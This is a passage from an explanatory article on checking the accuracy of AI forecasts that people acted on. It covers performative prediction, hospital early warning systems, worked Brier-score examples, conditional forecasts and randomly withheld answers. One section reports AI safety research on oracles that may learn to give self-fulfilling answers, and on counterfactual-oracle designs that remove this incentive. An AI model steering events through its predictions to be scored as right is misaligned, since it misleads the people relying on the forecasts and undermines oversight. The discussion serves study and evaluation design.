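# Checking the accuracy of AI forecasts that people acted on

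## How acting on a forecast hides whether it was right

A forecast gives the probability of an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. The usual way to check a forecaster is to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened. This works for the weather, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. It works much less well for events that people can prevent, because people respond to the forecast and their response changes the outcome used to check it.

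Many hospitals use software to estimate how likely a patient is to be readmitted soon after discharge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, describes what happens when such a model works as intended. A high-risk prediction prompts staff to arrange follow-up care, the care succeeds, and the patient stays at home. The hospital's records then show a predicted readmission that didn't happen, which is also what they would show if the prediction had been a false alarm.

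A forecast of this kind is self-defeating because people's response to it prevents the predicted event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives two more examples. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. A navigation app finds the fastest route home from a concert, and so many drivers take it that it becomes slow. The schools want their forecasts to fail and the app's makers presumably do not, but the effect on the record is the same. The general term in machine learning is performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. It comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence, such as "I promise", that performs an action instead of describing something.

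### What it means for a heeded warning to be right

If people heed a warning and the harm never comes, the warning can still have been correct about what would have happened otherwise. The baseline outcome is what would have happened in a case if nobody had read the forecast. This can differ from what would have happened if nobody had intervened, since a doctor may treat a patient without any prompting from software. An acted-on forecast is one that someone read and responded to in a way that could change the outcome. Even perfect records cannot supply the baseline outcome for an acted-on forecast, because the same patient cannot live through the same month both with and without the warning. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

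Forecasters are used to a milder problem: a single outcome reveals little about whether a probability was right. A 40% forecast is neither confirmed if the event happens nor refuted if it doesn't. Forecasters can address this by looking at many cases together. If a forecaster gives 1,000 cases a 40% risk and the event happens in about 400 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

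Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who gives every case the overall average will pass it without helping anyone decide which cases need attention. Evaluators therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.6² = 0.36 when the event happens and 0.4² = 0.16 when it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

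For a group of cases that all receive the forecast *p*, and in which the event happens with frequency *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The second is the unpredictability of the cases themselves, which no forecaster using a single figure for the whole group can avoid. The penalty is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the true frequency, which is why people trust the score. But *q* is the frequency in whatever outcomes the evaluator uses. If people intervened in those cases, the best score goes to the forecaster whose probability was closest to the frequency that resulted from the intervention.

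### A worked example

Suppose an organisation handles 10,000 cases a year, such as patients, loans or machines, and any of them may end in harm. An AI system forecasts a 40% risk of harm for 1,000 cases and a 5% risk for the other 9,000. Both figures are right if nobody acts, in which case there would be 400 harms in the first group and 450 in the second. Managers act on every high-risk case, which cuts the risk there to 10%. To keep the example simple, we assume they act only when a forecast prompts them to, so they leave the low-risk cases alone. The year ends with 100 harms in the high-risk group and 450 in the low-risk group. Together, the AI and the managers have prevented 300 harms.

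Now an auditor wants to know how good the AI's forecasts were, and compares them with those of a second forecaster, whose figures no manager saw. The second forecaster gave the same 1,000 high-risk cases a 10% risk. That was too low, since 40% of them would have ended in harm if the managers had not acted. The expected Brier scores for the group are as follows.

| Forecast for the high-risk group | Score on recorded outcomes (10% harmed) | Score on baseline outcomes (40% harmed) |
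|---|---|---|
| 40%, the correct forecast | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 10%, the wrong forecast | 0.09 | 0.33 |

On the recorded outcomes, the correct forecast has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.18, and the wrong one has 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. On the baseline outcomes, which the auditor cannot see, the correct forecast has an error of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, and the wrong one has 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. The recorded outcomes therefore reverse the true ranking. The gap between the two errors is 0.09 in both cases, which is the square of the 30-point difference between the forecasts.

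Increasing the number of high-risk cases from 1,000 to 100,000 would only make the auditor more certain of the same wrong ranking. Adding the low-risk cases, where the two forecasters agree and each scores 0.0475, would not correct the ranking either. Over all 10,000 cases, the correct forecaster scores 0.061 on the record and the mistaken one scores 0.052. On baseline outcomes, they would score 0.067 and 0.076, respectively.

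In the first row of the table, the correct forecaster's own score is better on the recorded outcomes (0.18) than on the baseline ones (0.24), even though the forecast has become badly miscalibrated. The score improves because an event that happens 10% of the time is less uncertain than one that happens 40% of the time. An auditor who tracked only this score from the years before the managers began to act into the years after would see it fall and might well conclude that the AI had improved.

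If the organisation trusts the mistaken audit and switches to the second forecaster, managers will see 10% where they used to see 40%. If that is too low to prompt them to act, the 300 harms will return. The second forecaster will get a score of 0.33 only then, though it should have had that score from the start.

The auditor can still check the AI's 9,000 forecasts of 5%. Nobody acted on them, so the recorded outcomes are the baseline outcomes, and the 450 harms among them match the forecast rate. The problem is limited to the 1,000 forecasts that managers acted on, which are presumably the ones the organisation bought the system for.

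If an AI forecasts a 40% risk of harm for 1,000 cases, managers act on the forecast, and 100 cases end in harm, the forecast may or may not have been right. The risk may have been 40% before the managers cut it by three quarters, 10% all along with their efforts having no effect, or 5% before they doubled it. The auditor can't tell which happened without knowing how the managers' actions changed the risk, and that depends on what would have happened if they hadn't acted, which nobody observed. Giving the forecaster credit for prevented harms could therefore reward false alarms.

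Acting on a forecast can also make a wrong forecast look accurate. Fybish and Susnjak describe this problem in models that predict death in severely ill patients. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the self-fulfilling forecast appears correct whether or not the patient could have lived.

### The early warning paradox

This problem arises in hospitals, which have long used early warning systems that turn routine measurements such as pulse and blood pressure into an alert that a patient is getting worse. Researchers have recently trained machine-learning models to do the same job, and often report that these predict better than the old systems, mostly based on comparisons using past records. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The early warning paradox* that such a comparison is flawed, because staff acted on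 the old system's alerts while the records were accumulating. When an alert led to prompt treatment and the patient recovered, the patient entered the data as someone who had never been in danger. The old system corresponds to the 40% forecaster in the example, and the new model, whose output nobody had read, corresponds to the unseen rival.

Logan Ellis and colleagues illustrated the point with a deliberately crude experiment on data from King's College Hospital in London. They tested how well haemoglobin level and age, each on its own, predicted death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin, or anaemia, can be a sign of a haemorrhage, which kills quickly but which doctors can treat, whereas they can't treat age. Haemoglobin predicted death no better than chance, and age was a far stronger predictor. Taken at face value, this result implies that a doctor called to an anaemic patient should go and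 see the oldest person on the ward instead, which Ellis and colleagues use as an example of an absurd conclusion.

The worked example shows how acting on a good forecast can make it score no better than chance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 50%. The AI scores 70% on baseline outcomes but 54% on recorded outcomes. If the managers had been slightly more effective and had cut the risk in the high-risk group to 5%, the AI would have scored exactly 50%, despite correctly identifying every high-risk case. Even better treatment would push the score below 50%. Logan Ellis and colleagues accept this conclusion, writing that in a perfect hospital a warning system would have a *negative* association with death in the records.

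The King's result is what one would expect if treatment had broken the link between anaemia and death, but the experiment did not test that explanation, because it had no comparison group of anaemic patients whom doctors left untreated. Haemoglobin might also be a poor guide to death in the next 24 hours for other reasons, for instance because many patients have lived with stable anaemia for years. The result is best taken as showing that the standard method can produce an absurd ranking in real hospital data, but it does not measure how much successful treatment contributed to that ranking.

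Logan Ellis and colleagues explain why correcting for treatments by adding them to the data is difficult, even with one variable and one treatment. Doctors give blood transfusions to the patients they are most worried about, so transfused patients may die more often than others, and a naive analysis would blame the transfusion. A transfusion also raises the haemoglobin level, which then influences whether doctors give another, so haemoglobin is repeatedly both an effect of treatment and a cause of it. The problem is harder on a real ward, where several vital signs go wrong at once and staff respond with several treatments at once.

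An evaluator also can't assume that the response to an alert did any good. The same paper cites two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In the first trial, the alerts led doctors to make more use of a recommended set of treatments. In the second, doctors more often stopped drugs that can damage the kidneys. Neither trial found any benefit to patients. At the non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, against 8.6% in the group without alerts. The managers in the worked example could therefore have made things worse, as in the third history. An evaluator who assumed that every unfulfilled warning had been successfully acted on would have misjudged these hospitals.

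The altered records also harm the next generation of models trained on them. These models may flag patients who will deteriorate regardless of treatment and miss those whom treatment could save.

### Forecasting contests

AI forecasters are now nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about public events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. That gap is well within chance (*p* = 0.935) and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark.

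People probably acted on very few of the forecasts in the spring 2026 round of the Metaculus tournament, in which bots answered 297 scored questions and professionals answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus gives as typical examples how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Tesla is unlikely to have changed how many cars it built because of a bot's entry in a tournament with a $50,000 prize pool. The round also covered elections, geopolitics and pandemics, where officials might respond to a forecast they trusted. Metaculus's comparison of the two teams by question type (binary, multiple-choice or numeric) does not separate out any forecasts that people acted on.

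The contests are good tests of skill because nobody acts on the forecasts. The recorded outcome is therefore the same as the baseline outcome, and the better forecaster gets the better score. But the absence of action also limits what a buyer can infer from the results. A hospital that installed the winning bot and treated every patient it flagged could not tell from its own records whether the bot was still forecasting as well as it did in the contest.

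## Deciding which claim to check

When an AI puts the risk of harm at 40%, an evaluator needs to know which risk it estimated. It could be the risk if no one intervenes, the risk if staff do what they would have done without the AI, or the risk after staff have read the forecast and responded. These risks can differ widely, so an evaluator who compares the forecast with the wrong one may mark down a good forecaster.

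### Four targets for one forecast

In the worked example, managers acted only when a forecast prompted them. Suppose instead that they would still act on a random 20% of the high-risk cases without a forecast. As before, acting on a case cuts its risk from 40% to 10%, and managers who see the AI's forecast act on the whole group. A forecast for this group could then have any of four targets.

| Target | Risk of harm | Who needs it |
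|---|---|---|
| No-action outcome: nobody intervenes for any reason | 40% | A manager deciding whether a case needs attention |
| Baseline outcome: nobody reads the forecast | 34% | An organisation deciding whether the forecasts are worth buying |
| Outcome under each action | 40% if left alone, 10% if acted on | A manager choosing between actions |
| Outcome after people read the forecast | 10% | A planner budgeting for the harms that will occur |

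The baseline figure is an average over the cases managers would have left alone and those they would have acted on anyway: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%.

A forecast of 40% is exactly right for the no-action outcome, 6 points too high for the baseline outcome (34%), and 30 points too high for the outcome after people read it (10%). The Brier penalties for these errors are 0, 0.0036 and 0.09. An auditor who scores the forecast against the year's records is comparing it with the 10% figure, whether or not the forecaster was trying to predict that outcome.

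The difference between 40% and 34% also affects how much credit the AI deserves. There would have been 400 harms if nobody had acted and 340 if nobody had read the forecasts, and in fact there were 100. The forecasts therefore prevented 240 harms, and the managers would have prevented the other 60 without them.

Doctors face the same ambiguity when they use a risk score to decide whom to treat. QRISK estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, and guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advise doctors to consider statins for anyone above 10%. To make that decision, doctors need to know the patient's risk without treatment, as *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains. Developers can try to estimate this risk by leaving out patients already being treated, but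 some of the remaining patients will start treatment within the ten years. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call this "treatment drop-in". If the treatment works, a score fitted to these patients' records will understate the risk of going untreated. A patient whose untreated risk was 11% might get a score of 9%, and their doctor might not suggest statins.

The scoping review found that developers of clinical models often leave unclear which quantity they want to predict. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) calls this quantity the "predictimand", by analogy with the "estimand" of a clinical trial.

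Even with a correct no-action forecast, a manager still needs to know how much acting would help. Two groups of cases could both have a 40% risk if left alone, but acting might cut it to 10% in one group and not change it in the other. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a 2026 review, warns doctors that most of the available models estimate how patients will fare under the care that similar patients received, and that a high predicted risk does not show that a particular therapy will help.

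### Forecasting the outcome of each action

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each action someone might take. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they predict global temperatures under several emissions scenarios. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such a forecast can be correct even when no single probability could be.

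They call a published forecast correct if it matches the probability that results from publishing it. Sometimes no forecast meets this standard. In one of their examples, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works, so a forecast above 50% leads to few cases and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many.

The managers in the worked example can create the same problem. Suppose they act on the whole group if the forecast is 25% or higher, and otherwise do what they would have done without a forecast. Any forecast of 25% or more will lead to a 10% harm rate and any lower forecast to a 34% harm rate, so the AI cannot publish a single number that will turn out to be right.

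If the managers responded more gradually, a correct figure would exist, but it might not be a good one to publish. Suppose the share of cases they act on rises steadily with the forecast, from none at 0% to all of them at 40%. A forecast of about 23% would then be correct, because managers would act on 57% of the cases and 23% of the group would come to harm. But that forecast would lead to about 229 harms, whereas a forecast of 40% would lead to 100. An organisation that rewarded its AI for matching the record would therefore favour the forecast that led to 129 more harms.

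The conditional forecast "40% if left alone, 10% if acted on" avoids both problems. It is true whether or not the managers act, because their response determines only which half applies. Boeken and colleagues call a target with this property "forecast-invariant".

This works only if the action completely separates the forecast from the outcome. Among other things, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. If a nurse who sees a high-risk score also checks on the patient more often, and nobody counts those checks as an action, the risk for "untreated" patients will still depend on the score.

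The other requirement is that nothing outside the forecast influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose the 1,000 high-risk cases consist of 500 with a 60% risk and 500 with a 20% risk, and that managers can tell them apart but the AI cannot. If the managers leave a random half alone, 40% of those cases will end in harm. If a forecast prompts them to look more closely and they leave only the safer half alone, 20% will. The harm rate among cases left alone would then depend on the forecast, even though leaving a case alone has the same effect as before. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for someone who knows only which variables can influence which, complete separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

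A conditional forecast settles what to predict, but the outcomes of actions that people didn't take are still missing. Boeken and colleagues therefore define two kinds of correctness. A forecast is observationally correct if it gives the right outcome probabilities for actions that people might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it gives the right outcome probabilities for actions that they will certainly not take.

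Suppose a rival AI forecasts "15% if left alone, 10% if acted on" for the high-risk group. Managers who choose the option with the lower forecast risk will act on every case whichever AI they use, and 100 of the 1,000 cases will end in harm, as both AIs predicted. Both forecasts are observationally correct, but only the original AI's is counterfactually correct, and nobody can tell this from the records. Someone who believed the rival would conclude that the managers' work prevents 50 harms a year, when it prevents 300, and might cut the budget for it.

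Which kind of correctness applies to a claim depends on what people do, so an organisation can change it. If managers left even a few randomly chosen cases alone, the 40% figure would describe something that happens, and the organisation could begin to test it against its records. This is the reason for withholding some answers at random. Withholding them also removes any temptation for a forecaster to misstate the half of a forecast that they know nobody would otherwise test.

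Boeken and colleagues also mention a simpler approach used by some Covid-19 forecasters, who predicted only a short time ahead, before new public-health measures could have had much effect. This works when the outcome arrives before people respond, which is rarely true of a hospital alert.

### Whether the reader makes the question obsolete

Some researchers want to build AI systems that only predict and never act. Such a system could still steer events through its predictions. One proposal to prevent this is to ask the system how likely an event is, assuming nobody will ever see the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in.

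In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If no forecast is announced, the chance of success is 40%. But announcing 40% would discourage people enough to lower the chance to about 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to about 23%, and so on down to 10%, which would be accurate if announced. So would 80% or 90%. The 40% forecast is accurate only if nobody hears it, and choosing which of the other three to announce also sets the startup's chance of success.

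Heitzig proposes reporting a range set by a mathematical rule that leaves the system no choice. Under some conditions, the range runs from the probability if the system gives no answer to the figure that repeated announcements would settle on. For the founder, these would be 40% and 10%. A range that wide makes the forecast harder to test because it is compatible with many different success rates.

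The objection is much weaker when the reader has to decide whether to intervene. If a doctor reads that a patient has a 40% risk without treatment and then treats the patient, the statement remains true. The doctor needs the untreated risk to decide whether to treat, which is why the scoping review says that decisions about starting treatment require it. A figure that already allowed for the doctor's response would be useless for this decision. If it were 10%, the doctor might conclude that the patient didn't need treatment, when the risk was low only because the doctor was going to provide it.

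This supports forecasts of what happens if nobody acts, but Heitzig is criticising forecasts of what happens if nobody reads the answer. The two are the same only if nobody would act without the forecast. If managers would act on 20% of cases anyway, the forecast for an unread answer is 34%, but a manager deciding about a particular case needs the 40% forecast for no action. The 34% figure is still useful to an organisation deciding whether to keep paying for the forecasts.

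The disagreement mostly depends on whether reading the forecast changes the outcome in ways that the reader doesn't control. An untreated patient's illness takes the same course whatever the doctor's forecast is. The founder, however, can't decide that bad news won't affect her or her investors. She could still ask for a more stable forecast, such as her chance of success with a given amount of funding and a given team. But if morale also matters, no list of actions will fully separate the forecast from the outcome, and Heitzig's objection still applies.

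### Asking what each answer would lead to

LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a prediction-only system called the Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of question that LawZero plans to ask during training. LawZero would tell the system that it may give a different answer, then ask how probable an event would be "if you were to output *q*", for various values of *q*. The question assumes that people read *q* and respond to it, unlike a question about an answer that nobody reads.

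For the managers with the 25% threshold, the right response is 34% for every *q* below 25% and 10% for every *q* of 25% or more. An evaluator could in principle check each of these claims separately, but the AI releases only one value of *q* for each case, and only that value gets an outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions "remains an open problem", and Heitzig lists the same difficulty among the open questions for the set-valued approach.

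Ordinary records are a poor way for the system to learn what a forecast causes, as opposed to what it reveals about the case. Cases that received a 5% forecast rarely ended in harm, but they were safe to begin with. Giving a high-risk case the same forecast would not make it safe. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore require the system to treat a released prediction as an intervention, meaning something imposed from outside that can change the future but carries no information about the past. They suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Their paper is theoretical, and it is unclear whether training on toy cases would teach a system how doctors or investors respond to a forecast.

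Bengio and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing which prediction to release. The released figure *q* should equal the probability that the system assigns to the event given that it releases *q*. They note that several figures, or none, may pass this test. If none does, the software that handles the system's output can choose a figure that comes closest to passing.

The worked example shows why an evaluator should be careful with that last option. With the 25% threshold, no figure passes. Among whole percentages, 24% comes closest, because it leads to a harm rate of 34% and misses by 10 points, whereas 25% leads to 10% and misses by 15. The software would therefore release 24%, which matches none of the four targets and is just low enough to stop the managers from acting on the whole group, so there would be 340 harms instead of 100. A safety check that compared this forecast with giving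 no answer would find no difference, since both lead to 340 harms. Asking for the risk under each action would avoid the problem, and a system that can predict the consequences of actions should be able to answer.

### Testing whether forecasts change outcomes

Much of this is unnecessary if people ignore the forecasts or cannot affect the event. An evaluator might therefore start by testing whether the forecasts change outcomes.

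Ordinary records are usually not enough to settle this. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that when a model always gives the same forecast to cases with the same features, the effect of the forecast generally can't be distinguished from the effect of the features. In the worked example, every high-risk case received a forecast of 40%, so there are no high-risk cases with a different forecast for comparison. Adding some randomness to the forecasts is one way to solve the problem.

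Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this before anyone deploys a model. They assign each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by the equivalent of a coin toss, wait for the outcomes, and use a standard statistical test to compare the two groups. Because the predictions are random, the groups should be alike in every other way, and any difference beyond chance must come from the predictions. If the event happens with probability *a* after one prediction and *b* after the other, the number of cases they need in each group, using the conventional 5% significance level, is about

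*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

Suppose managers act on every high-risk case labelled "high risk", and treat those labelled "low risk" as they would have without a forecast. The harm rates will be 10% and 34% respectively, and the formula gives 23 cases per group. A test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, because the formula makes the expected result only just significant. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would require about 47 cases per group. If the labels changed the harm rate only from 34% to 32%, the formula would require more than 4,200 cases per group, but the organisation sees only 1,000 high-risk cases a year. Gower-Winter and Krempl call situations like this, in which the effect is too small to detect with the cases available, "regions of indistinguishability".

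They also tried the method on real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop that had randomly varied where recommended items appeared on the page. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (*p* = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's data (*p* = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of repeated samples with *N* set at 100,000, which shows how many cases are needed to detect a weak effect. But a position on a web page isn't a forecast, so the data don't show how often real forecasts change outcomes.

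The main objection to random predictions is that many of them will be wrong, and people will act on them. In the example, labelling the 47 high-risk cases "low risk" would lead to about 11 harms that the correct label would have prevented. A random prediction that a patient will die could be worse still if it led doctors to withdraw treatment. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that such tests may be unethical in some settings. They suggest that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all if the effects are too subtle to detect without unacceptable harm and no other method is available.

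An older method distorts each forecast less. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) considers a search engine that promotes pages a model classifies as news. Those pages will get more clicks, and the model may use the clicks as further evidence that they are news. The paper proposes adding a small random amount to each live prediction and checking whether the model's later predictions change with it. Because this noise is unrelated to anything else, any such relationship must come from the effect of the earlier predictions.

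They tested this by adding artificial feedback to roughly 50,000 past records from a real search-engine classifier, and recovered the approximate shape of that feedback. The noise was small and would typically move a 40% forecast by two or three points. They measured the effect on the model's own later predictions, but an evaluator could compare the noise with outcomes instead. More noise gives a more precise measurement but makes the published predictions worse, a trade-off that *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes.

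A test that makes small changes to forecasts can also miss a large effect. If managers act on every forecast of 25% or more, moving a 40% forecast up or down by three points won't change what they do. The test will find no effect, even though showing them the forecast cuts the harm rate from 34% to 10%. Small changes work best when people respond gradually, or when many forecasts are close to the threshold where people change what they do.

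Testing with random yes-or-no predictions can also miss an effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl compare average outcomes, so if a prediction helps some cases and harms others, the effects can cancel out. They therefore say their method can show that predictions affect outcomes but can't show that they have no effect.

A null result is still useful if the test was large enough to rule out all but small effects, because small effects often don't matter. The forecaster whose figure is closer to the observed frequency gets the better Brier score, so people's response to a forecast can reverse the ranking of two forecasters only if it moves that frequency past the midpoint between their figures. In the worked example, the managers' response moved it from 40% to 10%, well past the midpoint of 25%. A response that moved it by two points would have left the right forecaster ahead, though it could reverse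 the ranking of two forecasters only a point or two apart.

If the forecasts have no effect, the recorded outcomes are the baseline outcomes, so ordinary scoring is enough to check a forecast of the baseline. It may not be enough to check a forecast of the no-action outcome. If managers ignored the AI but still acted on 20% of the high-risk cases, the record would show 340 harms. A correct forecast that 40% of the cases would end in harm if nobody acted would then appear 6 points too high.

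## Withholding a random share of the answers

An organisation can find out what happens when nobody reads a forecast by withholding a few of its AI's forecasts, chosen at random, from everyone. It can keep using the AI in all other cases. The procedure has five steps.

1. The AI makes its forecast, and the software records it with the date and time.
2. A random draw decides whether staff will see it.
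3. If they won't, the software seals the forecast, and staff handle the case as they would have without one.
4. Everyone waits for the outcome.
5. An evaluator opens the sealed forecasts and compares them with what happened.

A withheld answer is a forecast that staff never see because of the random draw, and the cases with withheld answers form the holdout set. Nobody reacted to these forecasts, so the recorded outcomes are the baseline outcomes, and the evaluator can check calibration and compute the Brier score as usual.

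The random draw that decides which answers to withhold comes after the forecasts, so that the forecasts can't depend on it. If the people running the AI knew in advance which cases the evaluator would check, they could put more effort into those, and an AI that could tell which cases they were might answer them differently.

The draw also has to be unpredictable, or staff can influence which cases enter the holdout set. Suppose again that 500 of the 1,000 high-risk cases have a 60% risk and the other 500 have a 20% risk, and that the managers can tell them apart but the AI can't. Managers who could choose which 100 forecasts to do without would probably choose from the safer half. About 20 of those cases would end in harm, and the AI's correct forecast of 40% would look twice as high as it should be. A random draw takes about 50 cases from each half, even if nobody has recorded which half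 a case belongs to. The chance of being withheld can differ between cases, as long as the evaluator knows each chance and corrects for it.

### What 100 withheld answers can show

In the original version of the worked example, managers act only when a forecast prompts them. If the organisation withholds 100 of the 1,000 high-risk forecasts, managers will leave those cases alone and about 40 will end in harm. The 95% interval around that result is

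0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.40 ± 0.096,

or roughly 30% to 50%. This easily rules out the rival forecaster's figure of 10%. On the holdout set, the correct forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.24 and the rival gets 0.33, which is the true ranking. The rival would come out ahead only if 24 or fewer of the 100 cases ended in harm, and the chance of that is less than one in 1,000. The price of the correct answer is about 30 harms that the managers would otherwise have prevented.

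The same data also show how much the forecasts help, which is separate from how accurate they are. In the holdout set, 40% of cases ended in harm, compared with 10% of the cases where managers saw the forecast. If 40% of both groups had ended in harm, the forecasts would have been accurate, but showing them to managers would not have reduced harm.

A holdout set of 100 is too small to distinguish between forecasts that are close together. If managers would have acted on 20% of the cases anyway, the baseline rate is 34%, and the interval runs from about 25% to 43%, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether 34% or 40% was the better forecast of the baseline. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 510 withheld answers, more than half of the year's high-risk cases.

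### The counterfactual oracle

AI safety researchers arrived at the same procedure while working on a different problem. Some had proposed limiting a powerful AI to answering questions, a design known as an oracle. But an oracle trained to give answers that come true may learn to give self-fulfilling ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. No human sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it was. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and is already switched off when people read its answer. The reward is

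*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity people asked about, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if not. *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score to an honest answer, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed. The oracle does best by reporting the value of *F* it expects if an erasure occurs. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so the answer can't change *F*. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of causes and effects, in which the real state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing it.

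Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the oracle's prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. The researchers trained a small neural network only on cases where nobody saw the prediction. Its error fell to zero on those cases, but not on the cases where people saw the prediction.

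No amount of training could have fixed that, because under the simulation's rules even a perfect forecast of the baseline is 30% too low whenever people read it. Its average squared error on the published cases is about 19. Training on those cases would push the forecast for the example company up to 10.5, the only figure that comes true when announced.

Wei Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that "erasure" means only that a case has been picked for training. For an evaluator, it means picking the case for checking. Dai also points out that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described the same idea under the name "counterfactual oversight". Christiano's version selects cases after the system has answered and in a way the system can't predict. The selected cases then can't differ systematically from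 the others, and Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on them must behave well on the rest.

This argument is sound for averages but weaker for rare failures. If a forecaster goes badly wrong in one case in 1,000, a holdout set of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Dai lists other problems that the design does not solve, including systems that learn to pursue something other than a good score on the current question.

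*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later variant in which answers are erased only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. People can read every real answer, so no case goes without a forecast, but the evaluator has no holdout set to compare the answers with.

### Silent trials before launch

A hospital can also withhold every answer for a while before it starts using a tool. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call this "silent deployment". The tool runs on current patients and the software logs its output, but staff don't see it. The hospital can check whether the forecasts are well calibrated for its own patients, whether they are worse for some groups, and how many alerts staff would have to handle.

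In some ways this is a cleaner test than withholding a random share, because staff see no scores and so can't learn from them or divert attention to flagged cases. It also produces more data. In the worked example, a silent year would give the evaluator 1,000 high-risk baseline outcomes instead of 100, but managers would have to wait that year before the AI could help them prevent anything.

A silent trial provides evidence only until staff begin to use the tool. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a hospital could then mistake the effects of successful treatment for "algorithmic drift", a decline in the model as conditions change. Suppose that two years after launch the harm rate in the high-risk group has fallen from 10% to 5%. The managers may have become better at preventing harm, or the risk without action may have halved to 20%, which would make the AI's forecast of 40% badly wrong.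 The silent trial can't show which happened, because it describes conditions before the launch. A current holdout set of 100 cases can show this, because about 40 would end in harm if the managers had improved and about 20 if the risk had fallen. An organisation that can do both should therefore run a silent trial first and keep withholding a share of the answers afterwards.

A silent trial is still subject to the early warning paradox if the ward has an older warning system, because staff will keep acting on that system's alerts.

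### A randomised trial in a court

A large test of the procedure took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court official called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person before trial. The commissioner chooses between a "signature bond", which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number was even.

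*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this was almost as good as a random draw. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. But each case got its number before its score, so staff looking up a criminal record could have known whether anyone would see the result. They couldn't have changed the formula, but they could have searched less carefully in odd-numbered cases, though there is no evidence that they did.

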